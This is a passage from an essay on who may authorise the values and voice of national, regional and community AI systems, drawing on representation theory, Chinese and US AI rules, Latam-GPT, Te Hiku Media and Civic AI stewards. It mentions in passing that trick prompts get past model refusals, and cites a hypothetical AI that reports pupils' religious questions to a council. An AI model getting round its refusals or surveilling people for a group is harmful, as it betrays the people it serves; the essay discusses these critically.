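An AI could give answers that closely resemble those of a country's citizens. A contractor might interview ten thousand of them and fine-tune a model until it gave each answer as often as they do, including the answers people in the delta give about the war. No parliament of two hundred members could match that resemblance. But nobody would have chosen the model to act for them, so it would have no more authority to commit the country than a novelist who writes in its voice.

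A country with a perfect survey of what people think would still need elections, because voters also use them to remove people from office. It would also need someone with authority to settle cases like the river council's vote on sanctions, where the members' opinions don't produce a group judgment.

A body can have people's authorisation and resemble them, yet still fail to win their acceptance. *Performing What Is Absent* (2024) studies the 155 people whom Chileans elected to write a new constitution. About 62% of them were not professional politicians, and they included environmental activists, feminist leaders and members of Indigenous communities. In September 2022, almost 62% of voters rejected their draft.

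Accountability raises a different problem for an AI. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of the word: punishing a representative who does badly, and getting her to explain what she did and why. Punishment works on politicians partly because they want to keep their jobs. A ministry can retrain its AI or switch it off, but there is little reason to expect this prospect to improve the letters the AI writes today.

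Mansbridge thinks punishment often works poorly on politicians too. She prefers to select representatives who already want what the voters want, and then to rely mainly on their explanations. People who train a model on their country's values hope for something similar. But this approach depends on knowing what the representative wants, which a questionnaire can't establish. The ministry can't rely on the AI's explanations either, because a language model's justification for a letter can be persuasive but have little to do with how the model came to write it. Officials therefore have to give the explanations themselves, and they are also the ones voters can punish.

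### The portrait inside every claim to represent

Pitkin largely assumed that the people being represented already exist, with interests that a representative can serve well or badly. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that representatives also portray the people they speak for. In his account, a maker presents a subject as standing for an object, which is related to a referent, and offers this claim to an audience.

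In the case of the Voice of the Delta, the maker is the foundation in the capital that built the AI, and the subject is the AI itself. The object is the delta as the AI portrays it, perhaps as a patient people who will accept a dam if the fish can spawn. The referent is the delta's actual inhabitants, some of whom are impatient. The audience is whoever is listening, such as the neighbour's engineers.

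People can reject such a portrait. Saward gives the example of Michael Howard, who led Britain's Conservatives into the 2005 election portraying the British as deeply worried about immigration. The vote did not support this portrait. A constituent can always answer, "who are you to tell me what I want?", which Saward calls reading the claim back. This is harder when people can't see who made the portrait, as is usually the case with an AI. A villager who disliked Howard's portrait of her would have known he was responsible for it, but the Voice's portrait appears to come from the delta itself.

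Saward also argues that claims succeed when they use terms the audience already recognises. A model trained on the delta's songs and court records can use a great many such terms, so it may persuade people that it speaks for the delta, whether or not anyone there has authorised it. He warns that claims to represent people can silence them, and that elites with privileged access to the technology for making such claims can use them as weapons.

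An AI might describe a people without acting for it. Thomas Fossen separates these two senses of representation in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*. When x acts for y, x represents y, but when x portrays y, x represents y *as* z. The national AI portrays the country as a liberator, or as an army that burned its own villages, when it tells the pupil about the war. It acts for the country when it writes to the neighbour that the country accepts the blame. Only acting for the country requires the authority to bind it, but a portrait can do harm without any authority.

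The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff explains part of this harm. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), she asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she argues that privileged people who do so have in many cases reinforced the oppression of those they spoke for, and that speaking *about* others raises the same difficulty. The foundation would therefore face this difficulty even if it said that the Voice only describes the delta.

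One remedy in the notes is for people to speak only for their own group, but groups don't have clear boundaries. Another is for people to speak only for themselves, but then nobody would speak up for those who can't. Instead of a general ban, Alcoff asks speakers in each case to examine their urge to speak, consider how their social position affects what their words mean, remain answerable for what they say, and look at the effects of their words. The foundation's engineers could apply all of this to the Voice. If they found that the neighbour had started quoting it to villagers who objected to the dam, they would have a strong reason to take it offline.

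### Spokespeople nobody elected

In 1895 Booker T. Washington, a Black educator, told an audience of Black and white southerners in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly". He promised white southerners the "patient, sympathetic help of my race". Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, uses Washington as an example of an informal political representative, someone whom an audience treats as speaking for others on public matters although no formal election or selection procedure chose them.

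On this view, an audience makes someone a group's representative by treating their statements as the group's own, relying on them to learn what the group wants, or inviting them to stand in for the group. Neither the group nor the representative has to consent. Salkin calls people "conscripted" if they don't know that an audience treats them this way or don't want it to. Townsend and Lupin describe spokespeople who repeatedly deny having that role but whose audience still treats them as having it.

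The same could easily happen to a cultural AI. A developer might release a model for translating the delta's dialect with a notice that it represents nobody. If journalists then asked it what people in the delta think of the dam and printed the replies, the notice would not help much. Salkin defines informal representatives as individuals or groups, so the representative here is arguably the developer, who could correct the journalists or stop the model from answering such questions.

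Group authorisation matters because, according to Salkin, only a spokesperson who has it can make concessions for the group. Washington strongly influenced what white audiences believed about Black Americans, but he could not give up their claim to equality. Likewise, the Voice may tell the neighbour that the delta would probably accept the dam, if that is true, but it can't accept the dam on the delta's behalf.

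Salkin places duties on audiences too. They should treat someone as speaking for a group only if they can reasonably believe that he knows enough, and have concluded that he is willing and that the group has authorised him or would do so. There may also be a presumption against treating him this way, which they would have to rebut first. So the neighbour would be at fault if it built the dam on the basis of the Voice's answers.

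People who speak for oppressed groups also have duties to consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. An AI could make consultation much easier, because it can interview every household in the delta in a week. Salkin does not require representatives to resemble the group, and members may even ask for an outsider. The villagers might sensibly prefer a foreign lawyer who consults them to an AI that has a perfect accent but does not consult them.

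### Seven candidates and four burned villages

Somebody still has to decide what the AI says about the fires. The government of the day has the best claim to write to the neighbour, since the constitution and the voters have given it foreign policy. It can apologise for the country by declaring an apology, but declaring that artillery burned the villages doesn't make it true. The government also has an interest in the answer, because the army is its own. If the AI's account follows the government's, a pupil may learn one story in March and another after the election in June.

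A legislature is slower and includes the opposition, so the people who lose a vote can at least argue in public and try again. French law referred to "operations" in North Africa until 1999, when parliament voted to call the Algerian conflict a war. In 2005 it voted that school curricula should recognise the positive role of the French presence overseas. Historians protested, and the government removed the clause the following year. So a parliament can correct an official account, but it can also impose a bad one. Historians could attack the 2005 clause because it had a text and a vote, whereas a sentence deep in an AI's training data would have given them nothing similar to attack.

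Historians are much better placed to find out who lit the fires. They can compare the army's logs with the position of the guns and interview survivors. But they have no mandate to decide whether the country should apologise, and audiences easily confuse the two roles. Salkin observes, as the Clayman Institute reports, that the public often treats experts on a group as if they spoke for it. An official academy also has the problem that the government may appoint its members.

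The headmen have an authority that no historian has. They may know the names of the dead, and the villages might accept an account from them that they would reject from anyone in the capital. But a headman whose own family fed the enemy may not want to talk about it, and he has no standing to speak for the capital. Religious leaders face the same limit. A bishop can tell an AI what his church teaches about marriage, but if he also decides how it describes the place of religion in law, he is settling a question in which his church has an interest.

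A company that sells to both countries will probably settle on a formula such as "accounts differ", which offends few customers but doesn't tell the pupil much. OpenAI's GPT-4 caused trouble in South Korea by giving this kind of answer about the Dokdo islands. A foreign company does have the advantage of not being beholden to the army. It is subject mainly to what the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane call market accountability, which works when customers can leave, but a pupil can't leave if her school has signed the contract.

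A random sample of citizens has no military or commercial interests to protect. In 2016, Ireland convened 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, an issue on which the Catholic Church had long had great influence. They recommended ending the ban, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The referendum mattered because voters authorised the recommendation, which the sample could not do merely by resembling the population.

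But a lottery often leaves out small groups. If the river country has two million people and two thousand of them come from the burned villages, each random pick has a 0.1% chance of being one of them. The chance that a panel of 100 includes none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. To be sure of hearing from the survivors, the organisers would have to invite them as witnesses or reserve seats for them, and either way the organisers would be deciding whose voice counts.

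The country could not avoid all this by training the AI on the whole written record. The army kept a daily log, while the villagers' papers burned with their houses, so the AI would read a thousand pages that mention artillery and perhaps two that mention soldiers with torches. Somebody also has to choose which archives to scan, so in Saward's terms the record has a maker, like any other portrait, though one who is harder to identify.

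These candidates suit different parts of the job. Historians should establish what happened and publish their evidence. The government should decide what to say to the neighbour about it, and the legislature should decide who does what. A panel of citizens could review the wording, provided the survivors testified.

The AI can tell the pupil that the army blames artillery, that survivors blame the army, and that the historians found the fires were beyond the guns' range. Someone still has to judge which account comes first and whether the survivors "say" or "allege", but this is far better than making the AI endorse one side's story because that side won the last election. The same approach can't work for the letter to the neighbour, because the letter must either apologise or not.

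### Values by decree in China and by purchase in the United States

China has gone furthest in letting the government choose. Article 4 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold the Core Socialist Values. It also prohibits content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

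These values are twelve terms that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including democracy, freedom and patriotism. The list alone would hardly determine what a model should say about a war, or even rule out criticising the government in the name of freedom. Its meaning in practice depends on the tests. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, regulators question models about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, and companies must keep databases of thousands of sensitive keywords and update them weekly. An earlier set of safety requirements, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a section on a bank of questions that test whether a model refuses to answer.

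A draft standard on training data, also translated by CSET, lists content that violates the socialist core values first among its risks. If developers remove such content before training, what the model learns about the past will already fit the official account, and it may have little left to refuse.

The 2023 rules remain in force, and the state has added to them. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national safety standard for these services, which took effect on 1 November 2025. By the end of February 2026, providers had filed 796 generative AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert. A draft of December 2025 extended the duty about values to companion chatbots and similar services (Picozza, *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI*, 2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes stricter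 enforcement this year.

Much of that enforcement has little to do with national culture. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content in a campaign against false information, impersonation, vulgarity and harm to minors. But when the campaign began in April, the regulator also targeted AI content that distorts traditional cultural works and classic literature, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). To police distortion, the regulator has to decide what counts as a faithful version, even of a novel that readers have argued over for centuries.

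The Measures govern how AI may speak to people in China more than who may speak for China. They give users a right to complain only about services that break the rules, so a user can report that a chatbot has strayed from the official values, but not that those values misdescribe her. They also cover only services to the public, so an AI that drafts letters inside a foreign ministry would seem to fall outside them.

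The United States has used its purchasing power instead. President Donald Trump's order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models should prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to bring their purchasing policies into line.

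The first principle would help the river country's pupil. The order also cites a real failure, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures such as America's founders. The second principle is harder to apply. The order tells developers to stay neutral, but it takes a side in a live political dispute by calling diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma. If a model gave the survivors' story more space than the army's, an official who works for the president would have to decide whether that was accurate or biased.

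The two governments differ most in how much of the market their rules cover. An American company that dislikes the order can give up federal contracts and sell the same model to everybody else, whereas a Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has no such choice. The order may still affect models sold to other customers, because developers might find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government.

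### A thousand Americans and a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried the random-sample approach in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and asked them what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

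Polis groups people who vote alike, and here it found two groups. After removing irrelevant and duplicate statements, the researchers kept those with broad support in both groups and rewrote them as principles for training. They left out divisive statements, including one that put the common good above individual rights. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff wrote. The public's version placed more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

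Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked with them found them equally helpful and harmless. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, disability and religion. So a company can train a model on rules from the public without making it less capable.

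The experiment is less encouraging for a country that is split over a war. If a rule needs support from both groups, it will be something like "be truthful about history", which the general and the survivor can both accept. The statement that soldiers burned the villages would never be adopted. The method finds what people agree on, but a country needs an authority mainly for matters on which they disagree. The participants also had no power to insist on anything, since Anthropic decided whom to ask, how to turn statements into principles and what to do with the model. In Pitkin's terms, they resembled the American public but did not have its authorisation.

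The models from that experiment are long out of date. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and its own staff wrote it.

### Who decided what counts as Latin American

Chile launched Latam-GPT, an open language model for Latin America and the Caribbean, on 10 February 2026. SpaceDaily quotes Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president: "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu." This was a representative claim in Saward's sense. Chileans had elected Boric, but his "we" included Mexicans and Bolivians, who had not. His science minister, Aldo Valle, said the project would counter prejudice and stop depictions of the region from always "looking the same", according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026).

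*What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (Levy Daniel, 2026) reports that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads Latam-GPT with the support of 65 institutions from 15 countries. *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) counts more than 60 institutions but only eight countries, so the reported membership depends on how each source defines a member. Two development banks and Chile's science ministry funded the project.

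The texts that institutions had in digital form and were willing to share mostly determined what counted as Latin American in Latam-GPT, without a vote by the region. *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (Brookings, 2025) describes a collection of more than eight terabytes that includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. A Quechua-speaking farmer who settles disputes by word of mouth leaves far less text for such a collection than a court, library or school does. CENIA's general manager has admitted that it will probably take at least a decade to meaningfully represent the region's full diversity.

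Meta, an American company, also had a large influence, although it took no part in that choice. Convergencialatina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026) reports that the model was adapted from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The regional texts therefore added to whatever Llama had already learned about Latin America. Levy Daniel adds that Copuchat, the team's public chatbot for collecting more data, runs on OpenAI's technology.

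The model could be tested on the region's own disputed war, the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879. Chile defeated Bolivia and Peru, and Bolivia lost its coast. Bolivians still commemorate the loss every year, and Bolivia and Chile teach the war differently. If Chilean institutions supplied far more text about the war than Bolivian ones, the Chilean-led model might give Bolivian schoolchildren Chile's version without anyone intending it. A Bolivian historian would need to see the training texts to find out. Convergencialatina described the February release as including data, but Levy Daniel wrote in May that the datasets were still not available.

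For now, these gaps do limited damage, because Latam-GPT portrays the region without acting for it and is only a base for developers to build on. The banks and the ministry can hold the project to account by withholding money, and CENIA had not said by May how it would pay for the next stage. If a regional bank used the model to negotiate on behalf of fifteen countries, the lack of authorisation would become serious, since no single government or parliament could give it.

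### When the state owns the nation's voice

The most serious objection to letting a state define a national AI is that the state can use it to silence everyone else who claims to speak for the nation, without banning anything. If the AI in every classroom and government office says that artillery burned the villages, a historian who has found otherwise starts to look like a crank. Foreign journalists will quote the AI because it answers in seconds and has the country's crest on it. Salkin lists occlusion and displacement among the complaints that represented people may have against their spokespeople. Both fit the survivors here, who would be hidden behind an AI presented as speaking for them.

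Some states punish people for contradicting the official account of their history. In 2022 a Chinese court sentenced Luo Changping, a former investigative journalist, to seven months in prison for mocking Chinese soldiers who froze to death in the Korean War. The case didn't involve AI, but a state that punishes such remarks is unlikely to let a chatbot make them, especially since a chatbot reaches many more people than Luo did.

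Defenders of national AI reply that foreign companies nobody voted for already choose AI's values. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an opinion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that paid raters and company philosophers have no mandate to represent anyone, and that no leading AI company lets outsiders help amend its rules. Its example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which began praising Hitler in July 2025 after xAI changed it. A country whose schools relied on Grok that week could only have waited for xAI to fix it. Having a minister who answers to parliament choose the values would be a clear improvement.

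The reply is much weaker in a state where no parliament can remove the minister. A company in California may describe the war badly, but it can't jail the historian. If the state replaces the company's model with a national one, the choice of values passes to someone who is no more accountable than the company and who also commands the police.

Even in a democracy, the reply supports having a national AI but gives no reason to make it the only voice. The river country's government needs an AI that states its position to the neighbour, and it has the authority to define that position. It does not need to stop the survivors from training their own AI on their testimony, or to keep the foreign model out of the library. So one test of a national AI is whether a citizen may lawfully offer the public another AI that contradicts it about the war. The American order leaves her free to do so, but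 the Chinese rules do not if her model's account violates the official values.

Latam-GPT offers a partial remedy because its makers released the model openly. A university in La Paz may train it further on Bolivian accounts of the war and publish the result without Chile's permission. But the university would need computers and engineers. Levy Daniel doubts that many in the region have them, and the survivors of four burned villages would have even fewer.

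## Minorities, Indigenous peoples and dissenting members

The fifth premise of the case is that the AI does not wrong the group's own members. The AI could wrong them even if the proper authority had defined it. Members of small groups within the country and people who disagree with most of their own group are most at risk, because they are outnumbered.

Suppose three thousand marsh people also live in the delta. Their ancestors lived there before anyone founded the other villages, and their language is unrelated to the national one. Their elected council trains an AI on old recordings and uses it in the marsh school, the clinic and the benefits office.

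### Defending a language and policing its speakers

The council's AI explains the ministry's forms in the marsh language and translates people's answers. When the national AI marks down a marsh child's essay for words it doesn't recognize, the council's AI explains them to the examiner. It also tells a teenager that a song with a guitar isn't a marsh song, and it gives the council the names of pupils who ask about another religion.

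Kymlicka's *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) has terms for these two uses. An external protection guards a group against the decisions of the larger society, as the AI does when it defends the essay. An internal restriction limits the group's own members to preserve its ways, as the AI does when it reports the pupils. Kymlicka values a culture because it gives its members options and a way to make sense of them. He accepts external protections that make groups more equal, but rejects internal restrictions that stop members from questioning their traditions, because these suppress the choice that protecting a culture is meant to support.

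The two uses differ in whom they constrain, which nobody could tell by inspecting the model, since both draw on the same knowledge of marsh language and customs. Some rules constrain both outsiders and members. Quebec's 1977 language law protects French against English, but it also keeps most French-speaking parents from sending their children to publicly funded English schools. The marsh council might similarly forbid members to sell recordings of their grandparents to a foreign AI company, which would take some freedom from a family that needs the money. Kymlicka accepts such limits when they are a by-product of protecting the group from richer outsiders, as when an Indigenous people bars its members from selling reserve land.

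The council might defend its reports on pupils in the same way, because missionaries from the capital have been visiting the school. But it could keep the missionaries out without collecting anybody's name.

### Whose tradition the AI learned

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, thought that defenders of group rights paid too little attention to power inside groups. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), she argued that one of the main aims of most cultures is for men to control women, and that much of this control happens at home, where public guarantees of liberty have little effect. The leaders who explain a group's traditions to outsiders are mostly older men, so a right the state gives the group may increase these men's power over women and girls.

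The council's AI could have this effect even if it has no rules about women. If the old recordings are mostly of men who held office, because those were the people visiting scholars interviewed, the AI will present these men's view as the marsh view. A woman who asks it about contraception at the clinic may then get the answer her grandfather would have given.

Making the AI more accurate would not always help members who dispute their group's rules. In 1939, Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, adopted a rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose husband was Navajo, and her daughter sued the tribe. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear such a case. An AI that accurately answered questions about membership at the time would have said that the Martinez children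 did not qualify.

Azizah al-Hibri, a Muslim legal scholar, replied that Okin judged other women's cultures from outside and overlooked how those women were reinterpreting their own traditions. Okin wanted women, especially younger ones, to take a full part in any negotiation over group rights. Al-Hibri's criticism doesn't undermine this proposal, because it gives the decision to the women concerned. Under it, younger marsh women would help choose the recordings and write the AI's rules, and they could block rules about marriage or the clinic that suited only the council.

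### Leaving when the AI runs the school

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would not interfere with the council. He holds that a group may live by its own rules as long as its members are free to leave. Okin answered in 2002 that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A girl whose family takes her out of school early and marries her off young has little education or money to leave with, and she may lose everyone she loves if she goes.

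Dissenting members can also lose property. Hutterites are a Christian group that holds its goods in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members expelled from a Hutterite colony for joining another church asked for a share of its assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada decided that they were entitled to nothing.

An AI that runs public services can make it even harder to break with the group. If the council's system is the clinic's only interpreter, a woman who breaks with the group may also lose access to her doctor. A boy who moves to the capital may have to ask the council for his school records. If members ask the system how to leave, its records may also show that they are considering it.

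Under a real right of exit, someone who stops using the council's AI could still see a doctor, with the help of a human interpreter or another program. She could take her records with her, and the council would lose access to her conversations. Children can't make this choice, so somebody outside the council has to be able to check what the school's AI tells them. A citizen who objects to a national AI in every public office is in a worse position, because she would have to emigrate to get away from it.

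Leaving can also harm the people who stay. Suppose a thousand marsh adults rate the AI's answers, and 520 want it to stop reporting pupils while 480 want it to continue. If 60 of the reformers move to the capital, the traditionalists will have a majority of 480 to 460. Engineers who retrain the AI on the remaining ratings will make it stricter, which gives more reformers a reason to leave. Members therefore also need ways to change the AI without leaving.

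### What Indigenous peoples claim

Kymlicka and Okin ask how a liberal state should treat its minorities. Many Indigenous peoples reject this starting point. They governed themselves before the state existed, and they regard control over their languages and knowledge as part of an authority they never gave up.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) supports them. Article 3 recognises their right to self-determination, and Article 31 their right to control and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) also cites Article 23, which lets Indigenous peoples set their own priorities for development. The marsh people could choose to get an AI before a better road, or to have no AI at all. However, the Declaration is not a treaty, and Australia, Canada,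 New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though they later endorsed it.

Article 35 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples allows Indigenous peoples to determine individuals' responsibilities to their communities. This seems to permit restrictions on members, but Article 44 guarantees the Declaration's rights equally to men and women, and Article 46 requires respect for everyone's human rights. Kriebitz and colleagues find a similar balance in human rights law generally, where communities may preserve and pass on their heritage within the limits of equality and human dignity.

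Even people who agree on these limits may disagree about who should enforce them. A state that took a people's land has little moral authority to instruct that people about freedom. Kymlicka himself thought liberals should generally not force liberal rules on Indigenous peoples, except in cases of gross abuse such as slavery.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance applied the claim to data in its CARE principles (2019), which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A university that put the marsh recordings online with clear labels would satisfy FAIR. Under CARE, it would also have to show that the marsh people benefit from the recordings and can decide who uses them. It would have to answer to the marsh people for the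 results and consider possible harm to later generations.

### Te Hiku Media and the recordings it would not sell

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes, or iwi. It had decades of radio recordings of native speakers, far more than its staff could transcribe by hand. In 2018 it asked the public to help build transcription software, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of themselves reading Māori sentences. Te Hiku used these recordings to train speech recognition software, and later made an app that helps learners with pronunciation. Nvidia, whose chips and free software Te Hiku used, reported in 2024 that the system transcribed Māori with 92% accuracy, and speech that mixed Māori and English with 82%.

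Te Hiku keeps the recordings under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. It regards itself as the guardian of the data rather than the owner, decides who may use them, and expects the benefits to return to Māori. Lionbridge, an American firm that collected speech for AI developers, was offering to pay Māori speakers by the hour for recordings. Te Hiku refused to hand over its data to outside companies. Schools had beaten earlier generations of Māori children for speaking their language, and Te Hiku's leaders did not want foreign companies to sell the language back to those children's descendants.

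Te Hiku could withhold its own archive, but not the Māori speech already online. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on audio taken from the web, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. That is more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded.

Te Hiku's control of its recordings is also open to question, because it is a broadcaster in the far north and Māori speak the language all over the country. If it turned down a Māori start-up in Wellington, the start-up would have much the same complaint as the marsh family with recordings to sell. Te Hiku can answer that volunteers gave it recordings of their voices for this purpose, and that another tribe is free to make its own. It claims authority only over its collection, which is much easier to defend than authority over the language.

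A community can also claim a say over an AI it didn't build. Public schools in Hawai'i have had to teach Hawaiian language and culture since 1987, and their teachers now use commercial chatbots. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 of these teachers. In one example, ChatGPT said that Hawaiians at first welcomed Captain Cook and that his visit "ended tragically" with his death, but left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. The teachers wanted a tool that would flag such accounts and show whether an answer reflected Western or Native Hawaiian experience. They also wanted it to trace the genealogy of each source, an important practice in Hawaiian culture. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should do this checking together, since a lone teacher has neither the time nor all the relevant knowledge.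 Their sample was small, but the approach requires much less of a community than training a model.

### Knowledge that should stay out of every model

Some people think certain knowledge should not enter any model, whoever controls it. In parts of Aboriginal Australia, people avoid naming the recently dead or showing pictures of them. Some knowledge is only for women, for one family or for one season. An archive can follow such rules. Mukurtu, a program designed with the Warumungu people of central Australia, shows each user only what the community's rules allow them to see.

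A language model can't do this with material from its training text. Training spreads what the model learns across billions of numbers, so there is no separate item to lock away or delete. Developers could train it to refuse certain questions, but trick prompts can get past refusals, as the Seoul tests showed. The marsh council could instead keep restricted songs in an archive and let the AI search it only for people entitled to hear them. That would control access, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who believes a grandmother must judge when a girl is ready for a song, and that the waiting is part of what the grandmother passes on.

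Collecting a community's knowledge for a model can also change that knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment, in a study of Southeast Asian language models, describes Indigenous communities that had no words for greenhouse gas emissions because outsiders had caused the problem. The data collection required new words, which brought in outside ideas and explanations. A model may then present these ideas as the community's own because they are in the community's language. The study defends the right of communities to refuse to take part.

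If the three elderly women who know the songs refuse to record them and die before any girl is ready to learn them, the songs will be lost. Their granddaughters may regret this, and they have a better claim than any university to take part in the decision. But if the women refuse now, they could still record the songs next year, whereas no one could remove the songs from a model that had already learned them.

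### One national model and many languages

Most governments that build a national model have to consider many peoples like the marsh people. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and the 2011 census counted 121 with at least ten thousand speakers. The census classed Bhojpuri, which more than 50 million people gave as their mother tongue, as a form of Hindi. An AI could therefore do very well at Hindi by official standards and still serve Bhojpuri speakers badly.

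India's central government owns the AI infrastructure, but *Sovereign AI* notes that linguistic inclusion and cultural norms are often the states' responsibility. In 1965, dozens of people died in Madras, now Tamil Nadu, during protests against plans to make Hindi the country's sole official language. Parliament later guaranteed the use of English.

A formula that the same paper proposes for planning national AI shows how easily smaller languages drop out. It measures a country's sovereignty as

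S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

where D, C and M are control over data, computing and models, N is how far the AI embeds local languages and values, and each w is the weight the government gives to that item. N depends only on how much the government spends on it and how productive the spending is. A planner who followed the formula would have no reason to fund Santali, a language of eastern India, if the same money produced quicker results in Hindi.

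Image generators blur regional differences too. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) reports that workshop participants in India who asked for Mughal miniatures often got a generic "Indian royal court". Models participants had fine-tuned on their own images did better.

Southeast Asia has more than 1,200 languages, and researchers released 35 language models for the region between 2020 and 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Even a language's name can be political. Malaysia's constitution calls the national language *Bahasa Melayu*, the Malay language, but some people prefer *Bahasa Malaysia*, which doesn't suggest that Malays come first. Singlish, Singapore's mixture of English and other languages, appears in writing mostly on social media, so a model that learns it there may pick up an anti-establishment slant.

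Indonesian nationalists chose Indonesian as the national language partly because it didn't favour the largest ethnic groups. The language has united the country, but it is also displacing many of the 700 or so others spoken there. By one count, 440 of those are endangered. In an early test, ChatGPT translated 28 of 30 sentences correctly from Indonesian into English, but none of 30 from English into Sundanese, which tens of millions of people speak. That model is long out of date. Families choose languages partly for what they can do with them, so an AI that makes Indonesian more useful could protect it against English while speeding up the loss of smaller languages.

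Models in smaller languages could help in schools. The Carnegie Endowment links the priority given to Vietnamese in Vietnam's schools to high failure and dropout rates among some minority pupils, and suggests using local models to teach young children in their home language.

### Stewards with an expiry date

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, an Oxford researcher, propose many small AI systems instead of one national model. Tang (2025), in *Communal AI for a Plural World*, objects that a handful of private labs outside Taiwan define what counts as aligned and cannot honour local traditions. But Tang does not want a state model to take over from the labs. Green and Tang (2025) want AI to strengthen people's ability to take part in decisions that affect them, ahead of profit or engagement.

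The project website Civic AI describes local AI systems called *kami*, after the Shinto spirits that belong to a particular river or grove. Each would be "a bounded local steward, not a universal governor". A school, a union, a faith group or a diaspora could each have one, and its members would govern it and be able to inspect it, contest what it does and shut it down.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* traces the proposal's six principles to the care ethics of the political theorist Joan Tronto. The builders should notice what the people closest to a problem see, make someone accountable, show that the system works, and let the people it harms force a repair. They should also make it easy to cooperate and to leave. The sixth principle, symbiosis, keeps the system local and temporary.

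Engineers have to impose limits on an AI, whereas a Shinto spirit stays with its river by nature. Civic AI's rules give each steward a stated purpose, an end date, and caps on its computing power, reach and data storage. A steward needs new authority and local consent to take on new tasks. External infrastructure verifies the caps, because a steward could become too powerful even while keeping to its assigned task. Twice a year, staff practise handing over its work.

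The project's example is a bot licensed for six weeks to help people after a flood. It keeps personal data for only 90 days unless the person agrees to a transfer. When a housing problem crosses a boundary, the bot passes it to a regional steward and logs the reason. In the sixth week it hands its maps and institutional records to the housing office, and someone switches it off. People's private conversations do not go to the next system.

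Teaching a language has no natural end point, as responding to a flood does. Under Tang and Green's proposal, the marsh school would have to keep teaching the language, but it would replace its AI tutor every few years and could reconsider the rules each time. The main public measure of success under the sixth principle is "exit readiness", which is whether a community can retire the system without being stuck. This would help the marsh people get rid of a bad AI, but it wouldn't help a girl who wanted to leave the community.

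Many institutions could afford the equipment. DemocracyNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens* says that a steward like the one Tang runs starts with a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory or a comparable machine, which it calls a significant investment. The social side of the proposal has been tested less. In 2024, after fake videos of public figures had lured Taiwanese people into scams, organisers texted 200,000 randomly selected people and convened 447 of them in 44 online rooms, where AI transcribed and summarised the discussions. Tang (2026) reports that 85% endorsed the main recommendations and that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year. Taiwan had also made platforms liable for such scams, so the fall can't be credited to the deliberation alone. The case also doesn't show that a steward would retire on time, since the AI only helped people deliberate.

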